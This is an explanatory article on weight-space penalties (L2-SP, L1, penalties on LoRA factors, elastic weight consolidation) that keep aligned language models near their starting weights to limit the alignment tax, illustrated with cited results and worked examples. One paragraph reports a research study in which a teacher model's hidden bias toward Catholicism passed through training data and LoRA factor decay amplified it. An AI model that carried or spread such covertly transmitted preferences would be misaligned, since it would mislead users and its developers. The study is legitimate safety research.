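# Weight-space penalties that hold aligned language models near their starting weights

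## What does alignment training change, and what can be lost?

Weight-space penalties keep a language model's weights close to their earlier values while further training changes how the model behaves. They are meant to protect skills the model already has.

A language model is, in effect, a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. What the model can do depends on the values of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error. A weight-space penalty is an extra term in the loss that grows as the weights move away from a fixed set of earlier values, called the anchor.

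### From pretraining to RLHF

Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most computing. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, and picks up grammar, facts and some translation, among other things. It does not reliably learn to answer a question and stop. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, answers George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later training stages, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

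Those later stages are together called post-training. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues next-token training on a much smaller set of examples, each a request followed by a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then optimizes whole answers. People compare several answers to the same prompt, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which one they would choose, and further training pushes the language model toward answers with a high predicted score, called the reward. Current recipes often add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

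In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied instruction tuning and RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. In comparisons between the largest versions of the two models, human labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. This tuning used less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3, so a little training changed the model's behaviour a great deal.

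Three RLHF methods matter for the experiments on penalties:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, scores the model's own answers with the reward model and adjusts the weights in limited steps so that high-scoring answers become more probable.
- Rejection sampling fine-tuning draws several answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and runs ordinary supervised training on the winners. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, repeat this cycle, sampling each time from the latest version of the model.
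- Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the point of comparison.

### Forgetting and the alignment tax

The same weights serve many skills. An update that makes a polite answer more probable can also change weights that translation or reading comprehension depends on, and unless the training data exercise those skills, nothing corrects the damage. Forgetting is a drop in performance on earlier skills after further training. The alignment tax is the loss of other skills that comes with alignment training in particular.

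Ouyang and colleagues supplied the standard example. Their scores for the largest models, with a few worked examples in each prompt, run as follows.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
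| HellaSwag, everyday reasoning (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The largest drops come with PPO, but some of the loss already appears after instruction tuning, and on HellaSwag the SFT model scores lowest of the four. The table gives only a rough idea of how much each stage lowers scores, because the PPO runs started from a different SFT model from the one shown, trained with some pretraining text mixed in.

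The last column shows OpenAI's fix, which was to keep training on pretraining text during PPO. This recovered most of the loss, but it requires the pretraining data, which developers often do not publish, as Lin and colleagues point out. Remedies that need only the starting weights are appealing in large part because anyone who downloads an open model has them.

Alignment training still lowers the benchmark scores of newer models. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences. The model's average over five benchmarks (general knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics) fell from 76.86 to 71.44. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.49 points after the same training, so the size of the loss depends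 heavily on the model.

The loss also depends on the task. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a variant of DPO and tested it on three narrow tasks involving financial filings. Its score fell by 0.55 points on extracting details from a passage, 3.52 on writing structured tool calls, and about 30 on sorting queries into five categories. The study used one small model and artificial preference data, so the exact losses probably won't apply elsewhere, but their spread is still a reason to distrust a single average across tasks.

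A wider survey by Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, is more reassuring. It compared models before and after post-training in almost 30 combinations of model and training. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with spikes on questions about culture and general knowledge, but brought substantial gains in mathematics. Larger models tended to forget less. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) had found the reverse in *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning*. When they trained instruction-tuned models on one further dataset, a 1.1-billion-weight model lost nothing on average, Llama-2-7B lost 6.70 points and Llama-2-13B lost 9.33. The smallest model scored so low to begin with that it had little to lose. It probably matters more that Harmon and colleagues mostly tested released models from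 widely used pipelines, while Li and colleagues ran the sort of sequential experiment common in research on forgetting. Most tests of weight-space penalties resemble the second kind, and may therefore start with more forgetting than a well-run production pipeline would cause.

### Measuring the trade-off

A useful comparison of training methods has to measure both what the model gained and what it lost, because a model that isn't trained at all forgets nothing. Researchers plot each trained model as a point on a graph. One axis shows the gain, measured as average reward, win rate against another model, or the share of held-out answer pairs that the model ranks correctly. The other axis shows scores on benchmarks of skills the model already had.

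In the experiment of Kim and colleagues, DPO on all the harmlessness data raised Llama's ranking accuracy by 8.67 points and lowered its benchmark scores by 5.42. DPO on a random twentieth of the data raised accuracy by 7.00 points and lowered benchmark scores by 1.08. The second run forgot far less but also learned less, and two results alone can't show whether a method is better or just changes the model less. Varying a method's main setting and connecting the best results gives its trade-off curve, or Pareto front, which shows the most retention the method reaches at each level of gain. Kim and colleagues traced this curve for DPO by varying β, which controls how closely DPO holds the model's outputs to those of the starting model.

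An invented example shows how to read such curves. Suppose a penalty gives a reward of 4 and a benchmark average of 58 when it is strong, and a reward of 6 and an average of 52 when it is weak. A rival method gives a reward of 5 and an average of 57. The rival does not beat either penalty run on both measures, because the strong penalty has a higher average and the weak one has a higher reward. But if intermediate strengths fall on the straight line between the two runs, the penalty would average 55 at a reward of 5, two points below the rival. One curve lies above another when its benchmark average is higher at every level of reward that both methods reach. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how much reward the developer wants.

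Reward and benchmark scores can both mislead. A reward is another network's estimate of human preference. A benchmark average stays flat if a model forgets ten facts and learns ten others, so Harmon and colleagues count the individual questions that go from right to wrong. They also warn that a wrong answer after training doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the knowledge. Some models trained on code answered multiple-choice questions with a number when the test required a letter. Yuan had the same problem partway through training, when accuracy on the extraction task was 61.6% with strict text matching and 98.8% with a scorer that accepted "Item 1" for "1".

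Some losses from post-training would not show up on the usual benchmarks. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models match human behaviour more closely than their post-trained versions do in almost every direct comparison. The average effect is small, but the gap widened over successive generations of Qwen models.

### Two remedies

One remedy is to add a weight-space penalty to the objective during training. The penalty strength, λ, sets how heavily movement away from the starting weights counts relative to the new goal. The L2 penalty treats changes to all weights equally, while elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes more for weights estimated to be important. Each value of λ requires a separate training run.

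The other remedy acts afterwards. Call the weights at the beginning of a training stage θ₀ and the weights at its end θ. Model averaging builds a new model with the weights

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

where α is a mixing ratio between 0 and 1. The calculation runs weight by weight. If one weight was 0.20 before training and 0.30 after it, α = 0.5 gives 0.25. Setting α to 0 returns the starting model, and setting it to 1 returns the fully trained one. A single training run thus yields a whole trade-off curve, because the developer can try many ratios and pay only for the testing.

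Both remedies leave the model nearer to θ₀ than plain training would. A penalty changes the path of training by favoring gains that require little movement. Averaging leaves training unconstrained, then moves the model part of the way back to θ₀ along a straight line. Lin and colleagues compared the two in RLHF and found that averaging worked better, though there is no obvious reason why the cruder method should.

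### Which model is the anchor?

Papers on forgetting use the word "pretrained" loosely. Lin and colleagues write in their abstract of "forgetting pretrained abilities", but their starting model, θ₀, is instruction-tuned. They produced it by tuning the pretrained OpenLLaMA-3B on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then ran RLHF on it. They measured the alignment tax relative to θ₀ and anchored their penalties to it. Kim and colleagues likewise call their reference model "pre-trained", although it is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained.

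The choice of starting weights limits what a weight-space penalty or weight averaging can protect. In the InstructGPT table, the reading comprehension score on SQuADv2 was 69.75 for GPT-3 and 65.90 after instruction tuning (SFT). A penalty anchored at that SFT model, and strong enough to stop all movement, would preserve the 65.90. It would not recover the 3.85 points already lost, and there is no more reason to expect averaging with the same SFT weights to do so. Studies of instruction tuning itself differ because their starting weights are usually the pretrained ones.

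The reported alignment tax also depends on the baseline. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the drop from the pretrained model to the final one, which includes the effect of instruction tuning. By that definition, the PPO model in the table lost 17.80 points on SQuADv2, compared with 13.95 when measured from the SFT model.

Anchoring RLHF to the pretrained weights would pull the model back toward a state in which it could not yet follow instructions properly. Ouyang and colleagues tried a similar anchor on outputs instead of weights. PPO normally includes a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's, with the instruction-tuned model as the comparison. They used GPT-3 itself as the comparison model and, on a model with 1.3 billion weights, raised the penalty to 100 times its usual strength. Reward fell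 sharply, and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover.

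## How does a penalty toward the starting weights work?

With the L2 penalty, the training objective becomes

L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

L(θ) is the loss on the new task, such as instruction tuning. The squared distance ‖θ − θ₀‖² is the sum, over all weights, of the squared difference between each weight's current value and its starting value. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) named this penalty L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". Other papers call it MAP-L2 or pre-trained weight decay.

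Training follows the gradient, which is the slope of the objective with respect to each weight. Here the gradient is ∇L(θ) + λ(θ − θ₀), so plain gradient descent with learning rate η makes the update

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) − ηλ(θ − θ₀)

The last term undoes a fraction ηλ of each weight's displacement at every step. With λ = 4 and η = 0.01, it moves a weight that started at 0.20 and is now at 0.30 back by 0.004, which is 4% of the distance. Like a spring, the penalty exerts no pull at the starting point and pulls harder the further the weight has moved.

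Ordinary weight decay uses almost the same formula, but its penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², has gradient λθ and so pulls every weight toward zero. The difference is clearest for a weight that has no effect on the new task. L2-SP leaves it at its starting value of 0.20, while ordinary decay keeps shrinking it, which can damage an old skill without helping the new one. The damage depends on the settings. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, multiplied together at each step, 10,000 steps shrink such a weight by only 0.2%.

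### The one-weight case

Suppose the new task's loss for a single weight is ½h(θ − θ*)². The value θ* is the best one for the new task, and the curvature h sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of it. With the penalty added, training settles where the two slopes cancel:

h(θ − θ*) + λ(θ − θ₀) = 0

Solving for the distance travelled gives

θ − θ₀ = [h/(h + λ)] × (θ* − θ₀)

The weight therefore travels the fraction h/(h + λ) of the way to θ*. For h = 4 that is 0.8 at λ = 1, 0.5 at λ = 4 and 0.25 at λ = 12. A weight that starts at 0.20 and has its best new value at 0.30 would end at 0.28, 0.25 or 0.225. The fraction also depends on h:

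| Penalty strength λ | h = 4 | h = 1 | h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The L2 penalty uses the same coefficient λ for every weight, but it restrains some weights more than others. It holds a weight most firmly when moving that weight would do little for the new task. Model averaging instead keeps the same fraction α of every weight's movement. Because h/(h + λ) doesn't account for the old skills, a weight moves most of the way to θ* if the new task's loss curves sharply along it, even when translation depends on that weight. Fisher weighting, the method behind elastic weight consolidation, is meant to address this problem.

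When the weight moves only part of the way to θ*, the new task gets a larger share of the possible improvement than the share of the distance covered. Halfway there, the loss above its minimum has fallen to a quarter of its starting value, which is three quarters of the possible improvement. At λ = 12, the weight covers a quarter of the distance and the new task gets about 44% of the improvement.

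In a real network the weights interact. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine approximated the loss of a whole network by a quadratic function and derived the same fraction. In their result, the fraction applies to directions in weight space instead of single weights. These directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. They call the assumptions behind this derivation highly simplifying.

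The formula describes where training eventually settles, but fine-tuning often stops well before then. Without any penalty, gradient descent with η = 0.01 and h = 4 covers half the distance to θ* in 17 steps, about as far as it would ever get with a penalty of λ = 4. A short training run therefore already acts like a mild penalty, and adding an explicit one may change little.

### The L1 variant

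The L1 variant replaces the squares with absolute values, λ Σ|θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ|, so it pulls each weight toward its starting value with the same strength at any distance. In the one-weight case, the weight moves only if the new task's slope at the starting point, h|θ* − θ₀|, is larger than λ, and it then stops λ/h short of θ*.

With h = 4 and λ = 1, the L1 penalty doesn't move a weight whose best new value is 0.2 from its starting value, and moves a weight whose best new value is 1.0 away by 0.75. The L2 penalty would move them by 0.16 and 0.80. L1 therefore leaves many weights exactly at their starting values, while L2 tends to change many weights slightly.

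The L1 pull reverses direction abruptly at θ₀, where training begins, and ordinary gradient steps handle this jump badly. In the image experiments of Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, L1 did clearly worse than L2-SP and in one setting worse than ordinary weight decay. They tried a specialised algorithm and then a smoothed version of the penalty, but some instability remained. The poor result may be due more to the optimizer than to the idea of changing few weights.

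A cleaner method is to apply the penalty as a separate step after each update. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) did this for both kinds of penalty in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a study of how hidden preferences pass from one model to another through training data. Their L1 step moves each weight toward its starting value by a fixed amount ηλ, or sets it to that value if it is already within ηλ of it.

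### A prior centred on the old weights

The squared penalty also has an interpretation in probability theory. Suppose that, before any new data arrive, each weight's best value is expected to lie near its starting value, with the uncertainty following a bell curve of variance σ². This expectation is a Gaussian prior centred on θ₀. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the new data, and taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

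L(θ) + (1/2σ²)‖θ − θ₀‖² + a constant

The most probable weights minimize the penalized objective with λ = 1/σ². Ordinary weight decay corresponds to the same prior centred on zero.

In this derivation, L(θ) is the total negative log-probability of the training examples. Most code averages over the N examples instead, which makes the matching strength λ = 1/(Nσ²), so the same prior corresponds to a weaker penalty as the dataset grows. This interpretation suits supervised fine-tuning, but the prior is only an analogy for PPO, which maximizes a reward rather than the probability of data.

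The idea is much older than large language models. Chelba and Acero (2004), in *Adaptation of Maximum Entropy Capitalizer*, wanted to restore capital letters in broadcast transcripts. They had a model trained on 20 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, but only 25,000 to 73,000 words from each broadcast source to adapt it with. Earlier work on this kind of model had used a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Chelba and Acero centred the prior on the newspaper model's weights instead.

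In their experiments, the model barely adapted with a prior variance of σ² = 0.01 (λ = 100 in the notation above), and its accuracy on held-out CNN and NPR text was 97.98%. With σ² = 3, it reached 98.62%. On the final tests, adaptation cut the error rate from 2.2% to 1.4% for CNN and NPR text and from 1.8% to 1.4% for ABC text. But even with the prior, adapting the model to CNN and NPR text raised its error rate on ABC text from 1.8% to 2.4%.

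Miceli Barone, Haddow and colleagues (2017), in *Regularization techniques for fine-tuning in neural machine translation*, applied the same penalty to neural networks. They trained translation models on millions of general sentence pairs, then fine-tuned them on about 200,000 from TED talks. The penalty raised the average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 31.20 to 31.25 for English to German and from 18.67 to 18.91 for English to Russian. Only the Russian gain was statistically significant. They wanted to avoid overfitting the small dataset and did not test for forgetting, which here would mean getting worse at translating general text.

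In *Recall and Learn*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020) derived the L2 penalty from the old task instead. They wanted to keep the pretraining loss low while fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, without access to its pretraining data, so they approximated that loss near the pretrained weights with a quadratic function. They had no data to estimate how steeply the function rises as each weight changes, so they used a single number for all the weights, which gives the L2 penalty. On this view, L2-SP approximates the pretraining loss, but only crudely when some weights matter much more than others.

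### What λ means inside Adam

Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so step sizes are similar whether a weight's gradients are large or small.

With Adam, there are two ways to apply the penalty. In the coupled version, the programmer adds the penalty to the loss, and Adam rescales its gradient together with the gradient of L(θ). In the decoupled version, Adam uses only the gradient of L(θ), and a separate step then applies θ ← θ − ηλ(θ − θ₀).

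For example, two weights might each have moved 0.001 from the start, with typical gradients of the new loss of 0.1 for the first and 0.001 for the second. With λ = 0.1, the penalty's gradient is 0.0001 for both. In the coupled version, Adam divides that gradient by roughly 0.1 for the first weight and 0.001 for the second, which gives pulls of about 0.001η and 0.1η, a hundredfold difference. The decoupled pull is 0.0001η for both, so matching the coupled pulls would require a decoupled λ of 1 for the first weight and 100 for the second.

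Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that the coupled and decoupled versions of decay toward zero are equivalent under plain gradient descent once λ is adjusted for the learning rate. They also proved that no single coefficient makes the two equal under an optimizer that rescales the updates to different weights by different amounts. AdamW, their decoupled version of Adam, cut test error on image classification by about 15% relative to the coupled version. Chen and colleagues made the same argument for a penalty toward pretrained weights, and their optimizer, RecAdam, applies the penalty outside Adam's rescaling.

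The coupled and decoupled versions also settle at different weights. Rescaling a gradient does not change where it equals zero, so a coupled run that fully converged would still minimize the objective written at the start of this section. A decoupled run stops where Adam's rescaled step balances the pull toward the starting weights. That step is usually no larger than about η for each weight, so a weight cannot move much further than 1/λ from its starting value, or about 0.003 when λ = 300. Loshchilov and Hutter showed, for a simplified optimizer with fixed rescaling, that decoupled decay is equivalent to a penalty that is stronger for weights with large gradients. Those gradients come from the new task, so this penalty also carries no direct information about old skills.

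For all these reasons, λ values from different papers cannot be compared directly:

- Miceli Barone and colleagues found 0.001 best, with the penalty added to the loss under Adam. They also left out the factor ½, so their value would be 0.002 in the notation used here.
- Chen and colleagues used 5,000 with a decoupled penalty that fades out during training.
- Feng and colleagues tried values from 10 to 1,000 for decoupled L2 in their main experiments, and they warn that these are not comparable to the same λ added to a loss.

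Even two decoupled penalties with the same λ can differ in strength. Loshchilov and Hutter's original algorithm does not multiply the decay term by the base learning rate, so λ = 0.01 removes 1% of a weight per step. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, gives a formula that does multiply λ by the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.00002, this makes the effect of the same λ 50,000 times smaller. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning λ separately for each implementation and comparing the resulting trade-off curves.

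The penalty requires storing a frozen copy of the starting weights throughout training. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, the copy takes 14 GB. AdamW's two running averages take 56 GB for the same model if each number uses four bytes, so the copy adds noticeably to memory use but doesn't dominate it. DPO and PPO usually keep the starting model in memory anyway to compare outputs, and the penalty can reuse it. The penalty adds little arithmetic. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine measured an increase of less than 1% per training step for an image network.

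### Penalties on LoRA factors

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a layer's starting matrix W₀ and trains only an update BA, the product of two thin matrices. The layer then uses W₀ + BA. B starts at zero, so the model begins at W₀. Because BA is the displacement from the starting weights, ordinary weight decay on A and B pulls the model toward W₀ without requiring an extra copy of W₀.

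With weight decay on an adapter, the anchor is the model to which the adapter was added. Suppose a developer instruction-tunes a pretrained model with an adapter and then continues training the same adapter in RLHF. Weight decay will pull toward the pretrained model, weakening the effects of instruction tuning as well as those of RLHF. If the developer instead merges the adapter into the weights and starts a new one before RLHF, the anchor will be the instruction-tuned model.

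Decay on the factors also differs from L2-SP because it adds a penalty of (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) rather than (λ/2)‖BA‖². If the update is a single number, x = ba, the value 0.04 can come from 0.2 × 0.2, with a penalty of 0.04λ, or from 0.4 × 0.1, with a penalty of 0.085λ. Training therefore favours balanced pairs, for which the penalty equals λ|x|, so the squared penalty on the factors becomes an L1 penalty on the update.

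Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and its singular values are the strengths of those patterns. The squared distance ‖BA‖² is the sum of the squared singular values, while the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values themselves. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025) explain in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* that minimizing the loss with decay on the two factors is equivalent to minimizing the loss plus λ times the nuclear norm of BA, within the adapter's rank limit. An update with one pattern of strength 4 and an update with four patterns of strength 2 both have a squared distance of 16, but their nuclear norms are 4 and 8. Unlike L2-SP, decay on the factors therefore favors changes concentrated in a few directions.

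The equivalence holds at the minimum but not throughout training. At the start, A is random and B is zero, so the penalty is positive even though the model has not moved. *GPart* (2026) points out that decay on the factors only sets an upper bound on the size of BA. The gap may be small in practice. *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021) reports that the penalty stayed close to the nuclear norm throughout training in a small image network built from factored layers. That paper also tested a penalty on the product itself, which for LoRA would be the real counterpart of L2-SP.

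The nuclear-norm penalty can concentrate the weight changes in very few directions. Kim, Kim and Ryu fine-tuned a model to classify the sentiment of sentences and applied the penalty to full weight matrices. The highest rank of any update fell from 749 without a penalty to 107 at λ = 0.001, 5 at λ = 0.005 and 1 at λ = 0.1.

Feng and colleagues compared weight decay on adapter factors with L2-SP in one experiment with Gemma-3-4B-IT. Decay on the factors of a rank-256 adapter reduced the effective number of directions in the update from 9.0 to 1.1. In full fine-tuning on the same data, L2-SP left this number almost unchanged, at 1,025 against 1,010. The training data came from a teacher model with a hidden bias toward Catholicism, and decay on the factors raised the share of answers naming Catholicism from 26% to 52%. These are small experiments, but they show that pulling weights toward their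 starting values does not always keep behaviour close to that of the starting model.

Decoupled decay multiplies both factors by 1 − ηλ, which multiplies their product by (1 − ηλ)². For small ηλ, the update therefore decays about twice as fast as it would in full fine-tuning with the same λ. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) corrects this by multiplying each factor by the square root of 1 − ηλ instead.

### The 2018 experiments

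Li, Grandvalet and Davoine's work on image classification made L2-SP a standard baseline. They took a ResNet-101 network trained on either ImageNet (everyday objects) or Places 365 (scenes) and fine-tuned it on smaller datasets with 30 to 100 training images per class. The new task needed a new final layer, which had no meaningful starting value, so they applied ordinary weight decay to that layer and L2-SP to the rest. They chose the penalty strengths by cross-validation and averaged accuracy on the new task over five runs. To measure forgetting, they put the original final layer back and tested the network on its old task.

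| New task | New-task accuracy (%): decay to zero | L2-SP | Fisher-weighted | Old-task loss (points): decay to zero | L2-SP | Fisher-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 (rooms) | 79.6 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 24.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 (breeds) | 81.4 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 30 images per class | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Caltech 256, 60 images per class | 85.3 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 16.9 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

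L2-SP improved performance on both the new task and the old one, so these experiments showed no trade-off between them. With little training data, staying near a good starting point also protects against overfitting, which probably explains the gains on the new tasks. The comparison somewhat overstates L2-SP's benefit, though, because the alternative was ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights away from their starting values. Part of the difference in forgetting may be damage done by that decay.

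The gains also depended on the new task resembling the old one. *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) extended the comparison to pictures of birds, cars, aircraft and flowers, and found ordinary weight decay very competitive with L2-SP. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) confirmed L2-SP's advantage on Caltech. But on datasets chosen to be unlike ImageNet, L2-SP did worse than ordinary decay, and weaker L2-SP penalties generally did better than stronger ones. The penalty hinders learning when the best new weights lie far from the old ones.

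Li, Grandvalet and Davoine expected Fisher weighting to help, but it did not improve accuracy on any of the new tasks. Their explanation was that accuracy on the new task does not measure how well the model remembers the old one. On the old tasks, models trained with the Fisher-weighted penalty lost 0.4 to 0.6 points less accuracy than those trained with plain L2-SP. They recommended plain L2-SP because it is simpler.

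## How does elastic weight consolidation choose which weights to hold?

The L2 penalty takes no account of which weights the old skills depend on. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight its own penalty strength, based on an estimate of that dependence. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the method for small networks that learn one task after another. The training objective is

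L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

where Fᵢ is the estimated Fisher information of weight i. Setting every Fᵢ to 1 gives back the L2 penalty.

### From Bayes' rule to the penalty

Call the old data D_A and the new data D_B, and suppose they are independent samples. Bayes' rule then gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + a constant

The first term on the right is the new task's loss with its sign reversed. The second is the posterior after the old task, meaning how probable each setting of the weights is given the old data. It contains everything the old data can contribute, so a developer who had it could in principle discard the old data.

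Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. Write Δ = θ − θ₀ for the displacement from the starting weights. If θ₀ is the peak, the slope there is zero, and a second-order expansion gives

log p(θ | D_A) ≈ log p(θ₀ | D_A) − ½ΔᵀHΔ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior. It has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 7 billion weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replaced H with the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the loss's second derivatives near a minimum but requires only first derivatives to compute. They kept only its diagonal, which has one number per weight. The quadratic term becomes ½Σ FᵢΔᵢ², and reversing the signs gives the EWC objective.

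Taken literally, this derivation also determines λ. If F is an average over old examples and L(θ) over new ones, λ should be the number of old examples divided by the number of new ones. A model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens and tuned on 10 million would need λ = 1,000,000. In practice, researchers choose λ by experiment.

The assumption that θ₀ is a peak is doubtful for aligned language models. Developers usually stop pretraining while the loss is still falling, and instruction tuning then moves the weights to suit a different objective. There is therefore no reason to expect an instruction-tuned θ₀ to minimize the pretraining loss, and the expansion should include a first-order term that EWC leaves out. However, a second justification for the penalty doesn't need this assumption.

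### Fisher information and KL divergence

Fisher information measures how strongly a small change in the weights changes the model's output probabilities. For a single weight,

Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y | x, θ)/∂θᵢ)²], evaluated at θ = θ₀

To estimate the Fisher information for weight i, we take an input x from the old data and draw an output y from the starting model. We square the rate at which the log-probability of y changes as weight i changes, then average this square over many inputs and outputs.

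The KL divergence between the starting model's outputs and the current model's outputs is zero when Δ = 0 and can never be negative. Its slope at θ₀ is therefore zero as well, and the first term that remains in its expansion is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ

*Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) lists this local match with KL divergence as a key property of the Fisher matrix. The match holds whether or not θ₀ minimizes any loss. The EWC penalty is therefore λ times a rough estimate of how much the model's outputs have changed on the inputs used to compute F.

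Suppose a model has a single weight, z, and answers yes with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at z = 0. Moving z from 0 to 1 raises the probability of a yes from 50% to 73%. The Fisher approximation to the KL divergence between these two distributions is 0.125, and the exact value is 0.120.

PPO's KL penalty compares outputs only on the prompts used in RLHF. With EWC, a developer can estimate F on other text, such as translations, and protect behaviour on that text without processing it during training. If the developer estimated F on the RLHF prompts instead, the EWC penalty would largely duplicate PPO's.

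### A two-weight example

Suppose two weights start at 0 and have Fisher values F₁ = 100 and F₂ = 1. The new task's loss is lowest when both weights equal 1, and it has curvature h = 4 along each. EWC with penalty strength λ moves each weight h/(h + λFᵢ) of the way from 0 to 1. At λ = 1, the first weight moves 4/104 of the way and the second moves 4/5.

The table compares elastic weight consolidation with an L2 penalty tuned to change the outputs by the same amount, as measured by the approximate KL divergence, ½Σ FᵢΔᵢ².

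| Method | First weight moves | Second weight moves | Output cost | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50.50 | 0.00 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.93 |
| L2, λ ≈ 41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 3.32 |

For the same change in outputs, EWC achieves 52% of the possible improvement on the new task and L2 achieves 17%. Model averaging does no better than L2 here, because training without a penalty moves both weights to 1, and averaging with α = 0.09 then gives the same weights as the L2 penalty.

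EWC's advantage in this example depends on an accurate estimate of which weight matters. If the estimate had swapped the two Fisher values, the new-task loss would still be 1.93, but the output cost would be 32.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, then trained it on the same digits with the pixels shuffled. When the penalty used the same coefficient for every weight, the network forgot less than with no penalty but could not learn the new task properly. With EWC, it did well on both tasks. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine found that Fisher weighting helped much less on pretrained image networks, so its advantage varies a good deal between settings.

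### Which labels to use

Fisher information is defined as an average over outputs drawn from the model. Many implementations instead use the correct labels in the dataset, which gives the empirical Fisher. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) states the usual reason, that sampling requires extra computation.

The true and empirical Fisher can differ widely. If the yes/no model above answers yes with probability 0.99, its true Fisher information is 0.0099, and nearly all of that comes from the one answer in a hundred that is no. If every label in the dataset is yes, the empirical Fisher is 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller. At a probability of 0.6, it would be only 1.5 times smaller. A larger λ can correct for values that are all too small by the same factor, but this factor varies with the model's confidence, so the error can also change which weights appear most important.

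Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared five methods. He split CIFAR-10, a set of small images, into five tasks of two classes each and trained a small network on them in turn. The table gives average accuracy on all five tasks after the last task, over 30 runs, with the best λ for each method.

| How the Fisher was computed | Accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
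|---|---|---|
| Every possible label, all old examples | 84.91 | 972 |
| Every possible label, 500 examples | 84.57 | 668 |
| One label drawn from the model | 83.77 | 817 |
| Dataset's label (empirical Fisher) | 83.28 | 817 |
| Dataset's label, gradients squared by batch | 83.38 | 667 |
| No EWC | 69.53 | 627 |

Van de Ven recommends computing the Fisher exactly on fewer examples rather than approximating it on more. The evidence is modest. The exact method beat the empirical Fisher by 1.6 points, but each average has a standard error of about 0.7. On an easier set of digit tasks, all five methods reached about 99%. Using EWC at all made far more difference than how the Fisher was computed.

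Calculating the true Fisher exactly for a language model would require a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. Sampling one token from the model at each position is a more practical way to estimate it.

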